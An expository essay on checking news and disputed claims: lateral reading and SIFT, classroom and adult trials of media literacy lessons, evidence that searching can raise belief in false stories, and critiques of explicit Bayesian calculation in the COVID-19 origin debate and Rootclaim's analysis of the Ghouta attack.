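Checklists of this kind fail because a site's owners control nearly every feature the checklists cover. Suppose that one policy website in ten is a front for a hidden sponsor, and that 80% of fronts and 90% of honest sites look professional. Looking professional then lowers a site's chance of being a front only from 10% to about 9%. Now suppose a search turns up a newspaper report that a lobbying firm runs the site, and that readers can find such reports for 40% of fronts but only 1% of honest sites. The chance rises to about 80%. The fact-checkers went straight to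 the stronger evidence without needing these figures.

### Lateral reading and SIFT, step by step

Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading, because they opened new tabs across the top of the browser instead of reading down the page. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Glance at the page and find the name of the organisation behind it.
2. Open a new tab and search for that name in quotation marks, adding a word such as "funding" if necessary.
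3. Read through the list of results before clicking on any of them, and note who published each one. The researchers call this click restraint.
4. Open several results from sources with a good reputation, and follow important claims back to where they came from.
5. Return to the original page and read it with this information in mind.

One fact-checker looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds before going to the site's "About" page. She found the Employment Policies Institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful", so she searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. The entry cited a radio story about a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office there. She opened the story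 to confirm this and reached her verdict just over two minutes after starting.

Mike Caulfield, whose comments on Bayesian thinking appear earlier, developed a similar routine for students. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, sets out four steps:

- Stop. Before reading or sharing something, ask whether you know the source and its reputation. If the checking starts to wander, stop again and remember what you wanted to know.
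- Investigate the source. Take about a minute to find out who produced the page, what they know about the subject and what they want. A video about the benefits of milk may be accurate, but a viewer should know if the dairy industry made it.
- Find better coverage. If the claim matters more than the page, look for a more trusted report. A reader who learns from a koala charity that koalas are extinct may do better to ignore the charity and see what experts say.
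- Trace claims, quotes and media to the original context. Find the full video, the original photograph or the research paper, and see whether the version you saw represented it fairly.

The project history *SIFT* describes the routine as a replacement for checklists like the CRAAP test, which Caulfield argued came from the criteria librarians use to choose material for their collections. Caulfield has also given a Bayesian account of fact-checking, but none of the four steps requires estimating a probability.

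### Trials in classrooms

Teaching a checking habit could help with stories that nobody has debunked yet. A fact-check, by contrast, mainly affects belief in the false story it addresses, as Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) found in *Debunking fake news on social media*.

In *A District-Wide Field Study in High School Government Classes*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested a six-lesson course in lateral reading with 499 high-school students in an urban school district. According to the researchers' summary, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, students in the classes that had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material.

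A public university in the northeastern United States tried adding checking lessons, based on an earlier version of Caulfield's steps, to some of its civics classes. Four instructors each taught some classes with the lessons and some without, so differences between teachers were less likely to explain the results. The 136 students who got the lessons had three class sessions on the method, three more to practise it, and three online assignments. The other 94 took the usual civics course.

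Before and after the course, each student judged four pieces of online content, some of them accurate, and explained their reasoning. They got full marks on a problem if they had searched beyond the page and reached the right verdict. At the start, only 7% of students got full marks on at least one problem. At the end, students who had taken the lessons got full marks on an average of 1.07 problems out of four, compared with 0.03 for the others. However, 39% of the students who had taken the lessons didn't get full marks on any problem.

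The course clearly taught many students to search elsewhere. How much it improved their verdicts is less clear, because a student who reached the right verdict from general knowledge could not get full marks. The final test also came only about two weeks after the last practice sessions. In a questionnaire before the lessons, students said they used such checks between "sometimes" and "often", but their answers to the test problems showed that almost none of them did. Surveys that ask people how carefully they check news may therefore greatly overstate how much checking they do.

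Students can also find the right information and misinterpret it. *Measuring what matters* reports on a biology teacher's ninth-grade students, who judged a website that denies human responsibility for global warming. Only 7% tried lateral reading before five hour-long lessons and 61% did afterwards, though there was no untaught group for comparison. Some students discovered that the site received money from large companies such as ExxonMobil and took this as a reason to trust it. They had followed the procedure but had not asked whether such a sponsor would be more likely for an honest climate group or a front for the fossil fuel industry, which is the informal Bayesian question.

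### What 64 studies found

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in evaluating sources, with 17,120 participants. On average, taught groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untaught groups (*g* = 0.42). If scores follow bell curves, the average taught person did better than about 66% of untaught people.

| Lessons or outcome | Average effect (*g*) |
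|---|---|
| All lessons in evaluating sources | 0.42 |
| Lateral reading | 0.55 |
| Thinking like a historian about a document's origin and context | 0.42 |
| Asking who wrote a text, when and why | 0.41 |
| Comparing and combining several documents | 0.35 |
| All lessons: effect on how people searched | 0.51 |
| All lessons: effect on judgements of credibility | 0.29 |

Lateral reading had the largest average effect, but its advantage over the other methods combined was uncertain. The difference was statistically significant only because the researchers used a more lenient threshold than usual. Lessons that let people search the open internet also worked better than lessons without digital technology, perhaps because they were closer to what people do at home.

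The lessons had a larger effect on how people searched than on how well they judged credibility, although judging credibility matters more for rejecting false stories. The effect on credibility judgments was 0.29, which means the average taught person judged credibility better than about 61% of untaught people.

Results also varied widely between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that a similar new study could find anything from a small harmful effect (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17). Few of the studies took place outside schools and universities, and those that did found smaller effects.

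### Whether the gains last in adults

A trial with adults gave less encouraging results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim, and a control group learned neither.

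Both methods improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the taught groups and the control group. By then discernment had improved in all the groups, including the control group, and taking the first test may have given everyone practice. The taught groups had therefore not necessarily forgotten what they learned.

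Lateral reading lowered people's trust in untrustworthy sources on average, while searching for claims raised their trust in trustworthy ones. People taught either method also seemed to search for information more, and neither method backfired.

Knowing how to check a story is also of little use to people who don't check. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, argues that lateral reading and SIFT depend on people overcoming their habits, their attachment to favourite content creators and the influence of algorithms each time they see a doubtful post. It suggests helping students change what they see instead. A student who follows better sources lowers the base rate of false stories in her feed.

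### When searching makes people believe false stories

Many guides to spotting fake news advise readers to look a story up. *Do Your Own Research*, by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, reports five experiments that tested this advice. The paper was later published as *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (2023). The researchers chose popular new articles by a fixed procedure, so that they could not pick convenient examples, and professional fact-checkers judged which were true and which were false or misleading.

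In the first and last experiments, the researchers encouraged or required one group to search online before judging the articles and compared it with a group that had no such instruction. In the other three, the same participants judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated each kind of article true.

| Experiment | Participants | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
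|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | 3,006 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | 1,054 | +7.1 | +2.1 (unclear) |
| 3. Articles three to six months old, same people | 2,022 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about COVID-19, same people | 386 | +6.7 | +3 (unclear) |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, search required | 1,677 | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to "false or misleading".

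Whether searching reduced discernment is less clear. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose by at least as much as belief in false ones, so searching seems to have made people more trusting overall. In the other three experiments, belief in false articles rose more, so people probably became slightly worse at telling the two apart. Most people who had already judged a true article from a mainstream outlet believed it from the start, so they had less room to improve.

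### How poor search results mislead people

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google searches and the first ten results. Of those who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 16% of those who looked up a true one. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which a search returns little credible information. Data voids are common for new false stories because fact-checkers may not have responded yet and reputable outlets may never mention the story, while unreliable sites copy it from one another.

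Aslett and colleagues found that people whose search results included unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. People who saw results only from very reliable sites were not more likely to believe it. This suggests that poor search results increased belief in false articles, but the researchers did not randomly assign the results. People who already leaned towards believing an article may have searched in ways that confirmed it.

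The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reputable sources were unlikely to use the phrase, so people who searched for it mostly found others who already accepted the claim. Sites that copy a story from one another can look like independent confirmation, but together they are little more evidence than a single source.

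### Why lateral reading can still work

These experiments encouraged people to search without training them to do it well. Participants received written recommendations, and changing the wording in a further experiment made little difference. Lateral reading also involves using a search engine, but the students in the classroom trials practised for hours. This difference in training may explain why the results seem to conflict with the success of lateral reading.

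The historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study show that untrained searchers lack skill in wording a search and choosing among the results. One historian left minimumwage.com to look it up, as a fact-checker would, but typed the name as "minimum wage.com" without quotation marks. She got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate, and soon gave up and went back to the site. In the lawsuit task, a fact-checker read the list of results for nearly 20 seconds, skipped the first three because they came from an organisation involved in the case, and then opened reports from news organisations.

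Lateral reading also involves searching for the publisher's name, which shows whether the publisher has a record of making things up, whereas searching for the headline shows who else has made the claim. A false story published this morning may have no fact-check, but the site behind it has often existed long enough for somebody to have written about it. Lateral reading may therefore succeed where a search for the claim leads into a data void.

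Searching for the claim can work too, as long as people judge the results. The claim-focused lessons in the German trial slightly improved discernment, with no sign of the harm that Aslett and colleagues found. Finding no other coverage is only weak evidence against a minor story in its first few hours, when even a true one may have none. It is much stronger evidence against a report as sensational as the jet in the cave.

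### Prompts, games and tips

Some interventions try to improve people's judgement without asking them to look anything up. In their overview, Roozenbeek et al. distinguish nudges, such as a reminder to think about accuracy, from "boosting", which teaches a skill and includes psychological inoculation.

An accuracy prompt might ask someone to rate the accuracy of one headline before they scroll through others. In trials by Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues, such prompts made people slightly less willing to share false headlines and had little effect on their willingness to share true ones. People became more discerning about what they shared rather than what they believed. This result suggests that some people share stories they would have doubted if they had stopped to think.

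Inoculation games teach players to recognise manipulative techniques, such as emotional language and attacks on opponents. In one trial, players then rated invented tweets that used these techniques, including one about a worldwide rise in left-wing extremism. *Measuring what matters* notes that the respected magazine *Foreign Policy* has published a similar headline about the far right. A player who had learned to distrust such wording might reject a sound article that a quick search would have supported.

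Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier trials of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more inclined to call everything false, including true news. Almog Simchon and colleagues later pooled more inoculation experiments and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. The evidence is divided, and a trial that tests players only on manipulative posts cannot resolve the disagreement because it does not measure whether they also become more suspicious of true news.

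Tips are usually about spotting false news, but they can also be about recognising reliable news. Sacha Altay, a co-author of the meta-analysis on untrained judgement, and colleagues compared the two kinds. Both improved discernment, but tips about false news did so mainly by lowering belief in false news, while tips about reliable news mainly raised belief in true news. Since most of the news people see is true, tips about reliable news could prevent more mistakes.

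*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an experiment with 1,336 people that compared several kinds of advice. Participants who learned to look for warning signs in the content itself, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both false and true news. Others learned to consult outside sources, through methods such as lateral reading and reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared. This group believed false news less and trusted true news more. General warnings about misinformation improved discernment less than lessons in checking did.

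Looking for warning signs in a story's content can make people doubt everything, because honest reports often have those signs too. Checking sources outside the story can turn up evidence for it as well as against it, so a suspicious reader can end up believing a surprising report that is true.

### Stories that pass a source check

Checking the source does not help much when a reputable outlet publishes something true but misleading. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story was the most shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. The authorities were investigating the death, but at the time there was no evidence that the vaccine had caused it.

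A reader who looked up the newspaper would have found an established publisher, and a search for other coverage would have confirmed the death. She would have had to ask how likely such a report would be if the vaccine were harmless to see the problem. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will die within two weeks for unrelated reasons, and a few of them will be doctors who had seemed healthy. She could reach that conclusion without a calculation, but the four steps of SIFT don't include the question that leads to it.

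## What happens when Bayes' rule is applied explicitly to disputed claims

Bayes' rule leads directly to the question that exposes the *Chicago Tribune* headline, but a sensible person might ask it without having heard of the rule. Enthusiasts and critics have argued for years about whether people learn anything new from the theory. A few people have tried to settle public disputes by assigning a number to every piece of evidence.

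### Chapman's charge and a reply

On his website Meaningness, the writer David Chapman argues that popular Bayesianism is common sense presented as mathematics. He was responding to a video by Julia Galef, a prominent advocate of Bayesian thinking. In his summary, she advised people to be less sure of their beliefs, and even less sure when they meet evidence against them. Galef also admitted that people can rarely use the formula, so Chapman couldn't see how it helped.

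Chapman wants high schools to teach probability, starting with simple problems about balls in boxes. This is close to the counting method, whose benefits lasted longer than the formula's in the teaching trials. But he objects to treating Bayes' rule as a sacred symbol, and worries that doing so makes people overconfident because they think mathematics justifies their beliefs.

*What Bayesianism taught me*, an online essay, answers Chapman with a list of lessons its author learned from the theory:

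- Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, although it may be very weak.
- Anecdotes are evidence too. Even myths about Zeus are evidence that he exists, because people would be more likely to tell them if he did.
- No threshold turns a probable belief into knowledge. The author used to act as if atheism were certain because it seemed very likely, and now considers that a mistake.
- Nobody can expect future evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction.
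- Two people can update correctly on the same evidence and end up further apart.

The lessons about absent and future evidence follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and is about to search for other coverage, which exists for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 such claims, she would find coverage for 45, of which 40 are true (89%). She would find none for the other 55, of which 10 are true (18%). The search can raise her confidence only if it can also lower it, because her average confidence across all 100 claims must stay at 50%. She breaks Bayes' rule if she plans to count coverage in the claim's favour but ignore its absence.

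That goes beyond being less sure of one's beliefs. Earl Warren broke the same rule when he treated the lack of sabotage as a sign of a conspiracy, so common sense is not always enough to follow it.

### How much an anecdote should count

Readers of the essay objected most to the lesson about anecdotes. One argued that an anecdote should usually change beliefs only slightly, because both sides of any contentious issue have anecdotes, but that well-known biases push people to change their minds too much. This reader thought the saying that the plural of "anecdote" is not "data" may be wrong in theory but protects people from that larger error. The essay's author preferred to get used to making very small changes. Another reader doubted that anyone could, because someone who hears about a man struck by lightning in his office has no exact estimate of the risk to adjust and won't behave any differently.

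Trusting each anecdote slightly too much matters when there are many of them. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true and a reader hears 20 independent anecdotes in its favour. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the probability rises to about 2.6%, but if she treats each ratio as 1.5, she becomes 97% sure.

The objection is stronger for subjects that people argue about, where they pick the anecdotes that suit them, than for everyday matters. As one reader pointed out, if four friends separately say they got sick after eating at the same restaurant, it makes sense to suspect the kitchen. To weigh an anecdote, a person needs to know how it reached them, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

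### Caulfield's check of a claim about Senator Schumer's family

Caulfield gives a practical example of informal Bayesian reasoning. He checks a tweet claiming that the Nazis killed the great-grandmother of Chuck Schumer, a US senator:

1. Before considering the tweet, Caulfield thought the claim had a reasonable chance of being true. Schumer is Jewish and of European descent, the Nazis and their collaborators killed perhaps 40% of that population, and everyone has eight great-grandparents.
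2. The tweet made the claim somewhat more probable. It was specific, it came through a feed from which he regularly removed unreliable accounts, and its other statement, about Donald Trump's father, was true. But it also felt "perfect", which he takes as a reason to check before sharing.
3. He found a 1998 *New York Times* article in which aides said that the Nazis had killed seven of the great-grandmother's nine children. The claim went from plausible to probable.
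4. He wanted to hear it from Schumer. The senator had attended one Holocaust event after another, yet Caulfield found no mention of the story in his speeches or the press. With each failed search, he became a little less confident.
5. An unreliable forum post mentioned a porch. Caulfield added that word to his search and found Schumer's statement at a congressional hearing. Schumer said that his great-grandmother and her family had gathered on their porch and refused to leave, and that they were machine-gunned there in 1941.
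6. Caulfield decided to call the claim true, while accepting that Schumer might have lied, exaggerated or misremembered.

Caulfield made a rough judgement without multiplying any probabilities. This was safer than calculating a precise figure, which could have misled him. If each of the eight great-grandparents had an independent 40% chance of being killed, the chance that at least one was killed would be 98%. But some may have died or emigrated before the war, and relatives who lived together often shared the same fate.

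Asking about likelihoods reveals a weakness in the final step. The aides probably heard the story from Schumer, so their remarks and his testimony are not independent. Much therefore depends on how likely he would be to tell this story at a hearing if it were false. He seems unlikely to have invented a story about his own family, but a relative could have passed on a garbled account that he believed.

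### What the word "Bayesian" adds

Every step in Caulfield's account would remain if we removed the word "Bayesian". He paused, looked for better coverage and traced the claim to its source, as SIFT recommends. We might lose the idea that belief comes in degrees, which let him become less confident after each failed search without giving up on the claim. He contrasts this outlook with plain doubt, which tobacco companies exploited by making people feel that the link between smoking and cancer was uncertain, without needing to disprove it.

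The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the word for a similar reason in Slate Star Codex's *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*. He contrasts Bayesianism with the views that claims are either proved or not, and that we should believe nothing. As a medical student, he discussed whether to commit a psychiatric patient who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. Another student wanted to commit the man if there was any chance that he would shoot himself. Alexander replied that there is some chance of that with anyone, so they had to ask how large it was. He compares probability theory to grammar, which native speakers rarely need except in unfamiliar cases.

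Chapman answered in the comments that hardly anyone holds the views Alexander rejects. He added that if "Bayesian" just means being rational and paying attention to evidence, the word is nearly empty. He is right about the word, but some of the essay's lessons are more specific. A teacher can ask students how likely they would be to see a piece of evidence if the story were false, and tell them that a failed search is evidence too. The teacher can do both without the word "Bayesian", and leaving it out might stop students from feeling that mathematics supports their conclusions. The name is more useful for explicit Bayesian reasoning, where the rule determines the result.

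### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, has been developing a method of explicit Bayesian reasoning called Rootclaim since 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a Rootclaim analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. The analysis started with the 14% cancer rate among Russian men in their sixties, adjusted for factors such as his healthy habits, unchanged hair and swollen face, and gave an 86% chance that he does not have cancer.

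Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which was that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the bet and argued that people caught the virus from animals. They agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions. In each one, each side argued for an hour and a half, and then both answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

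Miller relied mainly on the early cases. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, which also sold wild animals, and about half of the first 40 patients had links to the market. Wilf and Deigin pointed out that Wuhan has a major coronavirus laboratory. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the human airway and is absent in its known close relatives. In 2018, scientists at the laboratory and their American colleagues had proposed adding such sites to viruses. Miller answered that the proposal had been rejected, that the American team was supposed to do that work, and that no engineer would have chosen this particular site.

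Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander, who earned $1,000 for holding the stakes, raised his probability of a natural origin from about 50% to 90%. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis favoured a laboratory leak even more strongly than before. The question is still open, and both explanations are serious ones rather than fake news. Around the same time, Tetlock's forecasters gave a natural origin a 75% chance, while a poll found that 66% of Americans believed in a leak.

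The judges did not rely mainly on calculation. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before presenting his figures, and doubted that a Bayesian calculation was an appropriate way to answer the question. Van Treuren assessed the question separately by intuition and by calculation, and was relieved when the results agreed. He thought the numbers made his reasoning easier to follow but no more objective.

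### Which inputs drove the calculations apart

Alexander compared six calculations: those by Miller, Wilf, the two judges, Alexander himself, and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. The two most extreme results differed by a factor of more than 10²³. In the table, a likelihood ratio below 1 favours a natural origin. The prior odds favour a leak in all six calculations because they already account for the pandemic having begun in Wuhan.

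| Person | Prior odds of a leak | Ratio for the first known cases being at the market | Ratio for the laboratory having no known suitable virus | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4.4 to 1 | 1/4,000 | 1/1,000 | 485 billion billion to 1 for a natural origin |
| Wilf | 80 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 533 to 1 for a leak |
| Stansifer | 128 to 1 | 1/2,000 | 1/2 | 1,302 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 165 to 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 285 to 1 for a natural origin |
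| Alexander | 16 to 1 | 1/500 | 1/2 | 17 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | 5 to 1 | 1/333 | about 1/6 | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |

Miller's total was not a serious estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander wrote that Miller had convinced him it was "100% trolling". Without Miller, the largest gap on these figures is a factor of about 700,000. Among the four people who were not debating, it is about 77. (Alexander's article gives rounder figures of ten million and 50.)

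Much of the disagreement between Wilf and the four who were not debating comes from how they weighed the market evidence. If the four had used Wilf's ratio of 1/2 for the first known cases and kept their other figures, Stansifer's odds would have been almost even, and the other three would have favoured a leak by between about 2 to 1 and 15 to 1. If Wilf had used Stansifer's 1/2,000, his odds would have been about 2 to 1 for a natural origin. By contrast, all six counted the existence of the furin site as evidence for a leak, with ratios between 5 and 50.

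Miller reasoned that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 was a vendor at the Huanan market, so if an escaped virus could have surfaced anywhere in the city, there was only one chance in 10,000 that the first known patient would be a vendor there. Wilf replied that a crowded, badly ventilated market with the same vendors every day was a likely place for an outbreak, and that a later outbreak in Beijing had also begun at a seafood market. Miller said that imported frozen fish had carried the virus to Beijing, and that infections at the Huanan market had doubled no faster than elsewhere.

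Wilf also accused his opponents of using only half of the likelihood ratio, because a natural outbreak might not have begun at this market either. If a natural outbreak had a 3% chance of starting there, Miller's 1 in 10,000 for an escaped virus gives a ratio of 1/300. If an escaped virus had a 1% chance of surfacing there first, the ratio is 1/3. Alexander began with 1/10,000 and raised it to 1/2,500 because the market represented perhaps a quarter of the city's opportunities for a natural spillover. He then raised it to 1/500, partly because Wilf disagreed so strongly.

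Similar totals could also hide large disagreements. Van Treuren's prior odds were 33 times Filan's, but other differences mostly cancelled this out.

### Rootclaim's analysis of the Ghouta attack

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. Rootclaim's *Who carried out the chemical attack in Ghouta on August 21, 2013?* (2020) compares two explanations, an attack by the Syrian army and one by the opposition group Liwa al-Islam.

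| Evidence, in Rootclaim's order | Effect on the odds | Chance that the army did it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, based mainly on motive | | 67% |
| A large amount of sarin, which the army was known to hold | 9 times in favour of the army | 95% |
| Rockets of a type the army made and used | None | 95% |
| Videos apparently showing opposition fighters firing such rockets | 8 times in favour of the opposition | 69% |
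| A launch site in opposition territory | Army divided by 3, opposition multiplied by 15 | 7% |
| No reliable intelligence made public | Army divided by 2 | 3.6% |
| A reported second attack, at Moadamiyah | None | 3.6% |

Rootclaim therefore gave a 96% chance that the opposition was responsible, up from 87% originally. In 2021 it added that the videos had been matched to a field in opposition territory, where seven rocket trajectories also crossed. It considered the issue closed and said that "standard human reasoning" was now enough.

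Investigators have reached the opposite conclusion. Human Rights Watch (2013) studied witness accounts, rocket remains and victims' symptoms, and found that the evidence "strongly suggests" government forces were responsible. The US said the rockets had come from government-held territory. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin. Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) also holds the government responsible in a legal complaint about the attacks.

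Rootclaim argues that some of the early evidence was wrong, because the rockets could not have flown as far as investigators first assumed. That justifies re-examining the launch site, but not dismissing the other evidence. Rootclaim gave no weight to the second attack because it thought the reports were probably due to confusion, though it admitted that an attack on that scale would point to the army. Human Rights Watch documented attacks on two suburbs 16 kilometres apart, and Open Society Justice Initiative lists Moadamiyah among the places hit by chemical weapons. If a double attack were ten times as likely to come from the army, this alone would raise Rootclaim's final probability that the army was responsible from 3.6% to about 27%.

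People can also reach the investigators' conclusion without numbers. al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* points out that Assad's forces were already firing on Ghouta, that the victims were on the rebel side, and that the government had admitted having chemical weapons. This argument is less detailed than Rootclaim's, but it depends less on a disputed video.

More evidence may emerge in court. Ynetnews' *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026) reports that Syria's new government has arrested a former colonel, Ahmad Habib Ali, who allegedly managed sarin stocks and supervised the production of about 20 chemical bombs. The arrest is weak evidence about Ghouta in particular, especially since the government that made it replaced the one he served. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should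 not charge any detainee without identifying a specific incident and evidence. For now, the published investigations are a better guide than Rootclaim's 96% estimate.

### How explicit calculations go wrong

Both cases involved multiplying the factors for linked pieces of evidence. Rootclaim counted the videos as evidence that the opposition was responsible, by a factor of 8, then used their match with the terrain to support the launch site, which had a much larger effect. If someone had staged the videos in a suitable field, the match would tell us little. Removing the launch-site step would leave a 53% chance that the army was responsible. This overcorrects, because the rockets' range and direction are separate evidence, but it shows how much the result depends on that step.

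Miller listed eight reasons why the laboratory could not or would not have made the virus, such as having no suitable virus to start from, no reason to find it interesting and no publications about it. Multiplying the odds for each reason gives a billion to one against a leak. But the reasons are not independent, because a laboratory that had secretly collected a suitable virus would be more likely to have studied it and published nothing. In a smaller example from Alexander, engineers have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing an odd furin site and a 1 in 20 chance of adding another odd feature. The chance of both is 1 in 200 only if the choices are independent. If engineers who made the first choice had an even chance of making the second, the chance of both would be 1 in 20.

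Another fault is using likelihood ratios that are too extreme. In Wilf's example, a prosecutor says that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA at a crime scene. But laboratories make mistakes and people can plant evidence, and the chance of either limits the likelihood ratio, much as a possible shared source limits the value of many witnesses. Wilf allowed for such errors in his own figures, giving the furin site a ratio of 20 in favour of a leak, although he said he could have argued for a million.

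Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that the judges in effect averaged his cautious figures with Miller's extreme ones, which favoured Miller. The judges deny that the numbers decided their verdicts, but the difficulty is real, because ratios are not comparable if one person has allowed for unknown errors and another has not. There is also no agreement on how much to allow. Alexander notes that too much caution gives absurd results as well. If a person lists 100 things that could stop the sun from rising tomorrow and is only 99% sure that each won't happen, the chance of a sunrise falls to about 37%.

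A calculation can also omit an explanation, as the recipient of the mail-order prophet's letters did. Rootclaim's Ghouta analysis considered deliberate attacks. When a reader suggested that opposition fighters had hit the area by accident, Rootclaim replied that it had not ruled this out but thought the number and spread of the rockets pointed to a deliberate attack. In the COVID-19 debate, Deigin proposed that scientists might have imitated natural features on purpose. This could be used to explain away any evidence of a natural origin. Alexander thinks Rootclaim handles it properly by multiplying the chance of each feature arising naturally by the chance that the scientists wanted to imitate nature, so that the extra assumption lowers the resulting probability.

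People can also exaggerate the strength of evidence by choosing it after seeing the data. If a virus has 50 independent features, each with a one-in-50 chance of looking suspicious, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. *Auditing the Odds* (Lingenfelter, 2026) describes an argument that a pattern in the COVID-19 virus's genome is extremely rare. The people who made this argument chose which enzymes and which statistic to use after they knew the genome.

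### What the numbers let other people see

*When Bayesian Numbers Look Firmer Than They Are* (Lingenfelter, 2026) argues that Bayes' rule moves judgement into the calculation rather than removing it. A ratio of 12.7 may mean no more than "somewhat more likely". But readers who see the inputs can challenge them, as in Hendrickson's football example.

Because the inputs are published, readers can see that the market ratio matters more than the furin site in the COVID-19 dispute, and can test what happens if that ratio changes. They can also find errors. The two factors that Rootclaim lists for the Ghouta launch site would put the probability that the army was responsible at about 5%, not 7%. Alexander's first calculation put the chance of a natural origin at 99.999%, and correcting his errors lowered it to 95%. Even he used his intuition to check the formula rather than the reverse, since he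 had planned to ignore the first result and keep his estimate of about 90%.

Finding the source of a disagreement does not always resolve it. After 15 hours of debate and further correspondence, Alexander still could not work out why Wilf was so sure. Wilf thought Alexander's intuition about coincidences kept him from following the argument.

These cases cannot show whether explicit calculation works better or worse than ordinary judgement. People choose such disputes because the answer is unclear, so nobody can score the results, and nobody asked a similar group to judge the same evidence without numbers. Wilf and Miller were not typical either, since both were confident enough to risk $100,000 and Miller was an exceptional debater whose knowledge of the subject Wilf openly admired. Alexander also left out a detailed Bayesian analysis by Michael Weissman that favoured a leak, because converting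 it to the same format would have taken too long. People who do no calculations also disagree enormously. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of a natural origin, their odds differ by a factor of almost 10,000.

Alexander proposes a better test, in which Wilf would train five people in his method and have them analyse the same difficult questions without comparing notes. If their answers agreed, the method would at least be reliable, though all five might have made the same mistake. Alexander also suggests that Wilf enter forecasting contests, where he could eventually check his answers against events.
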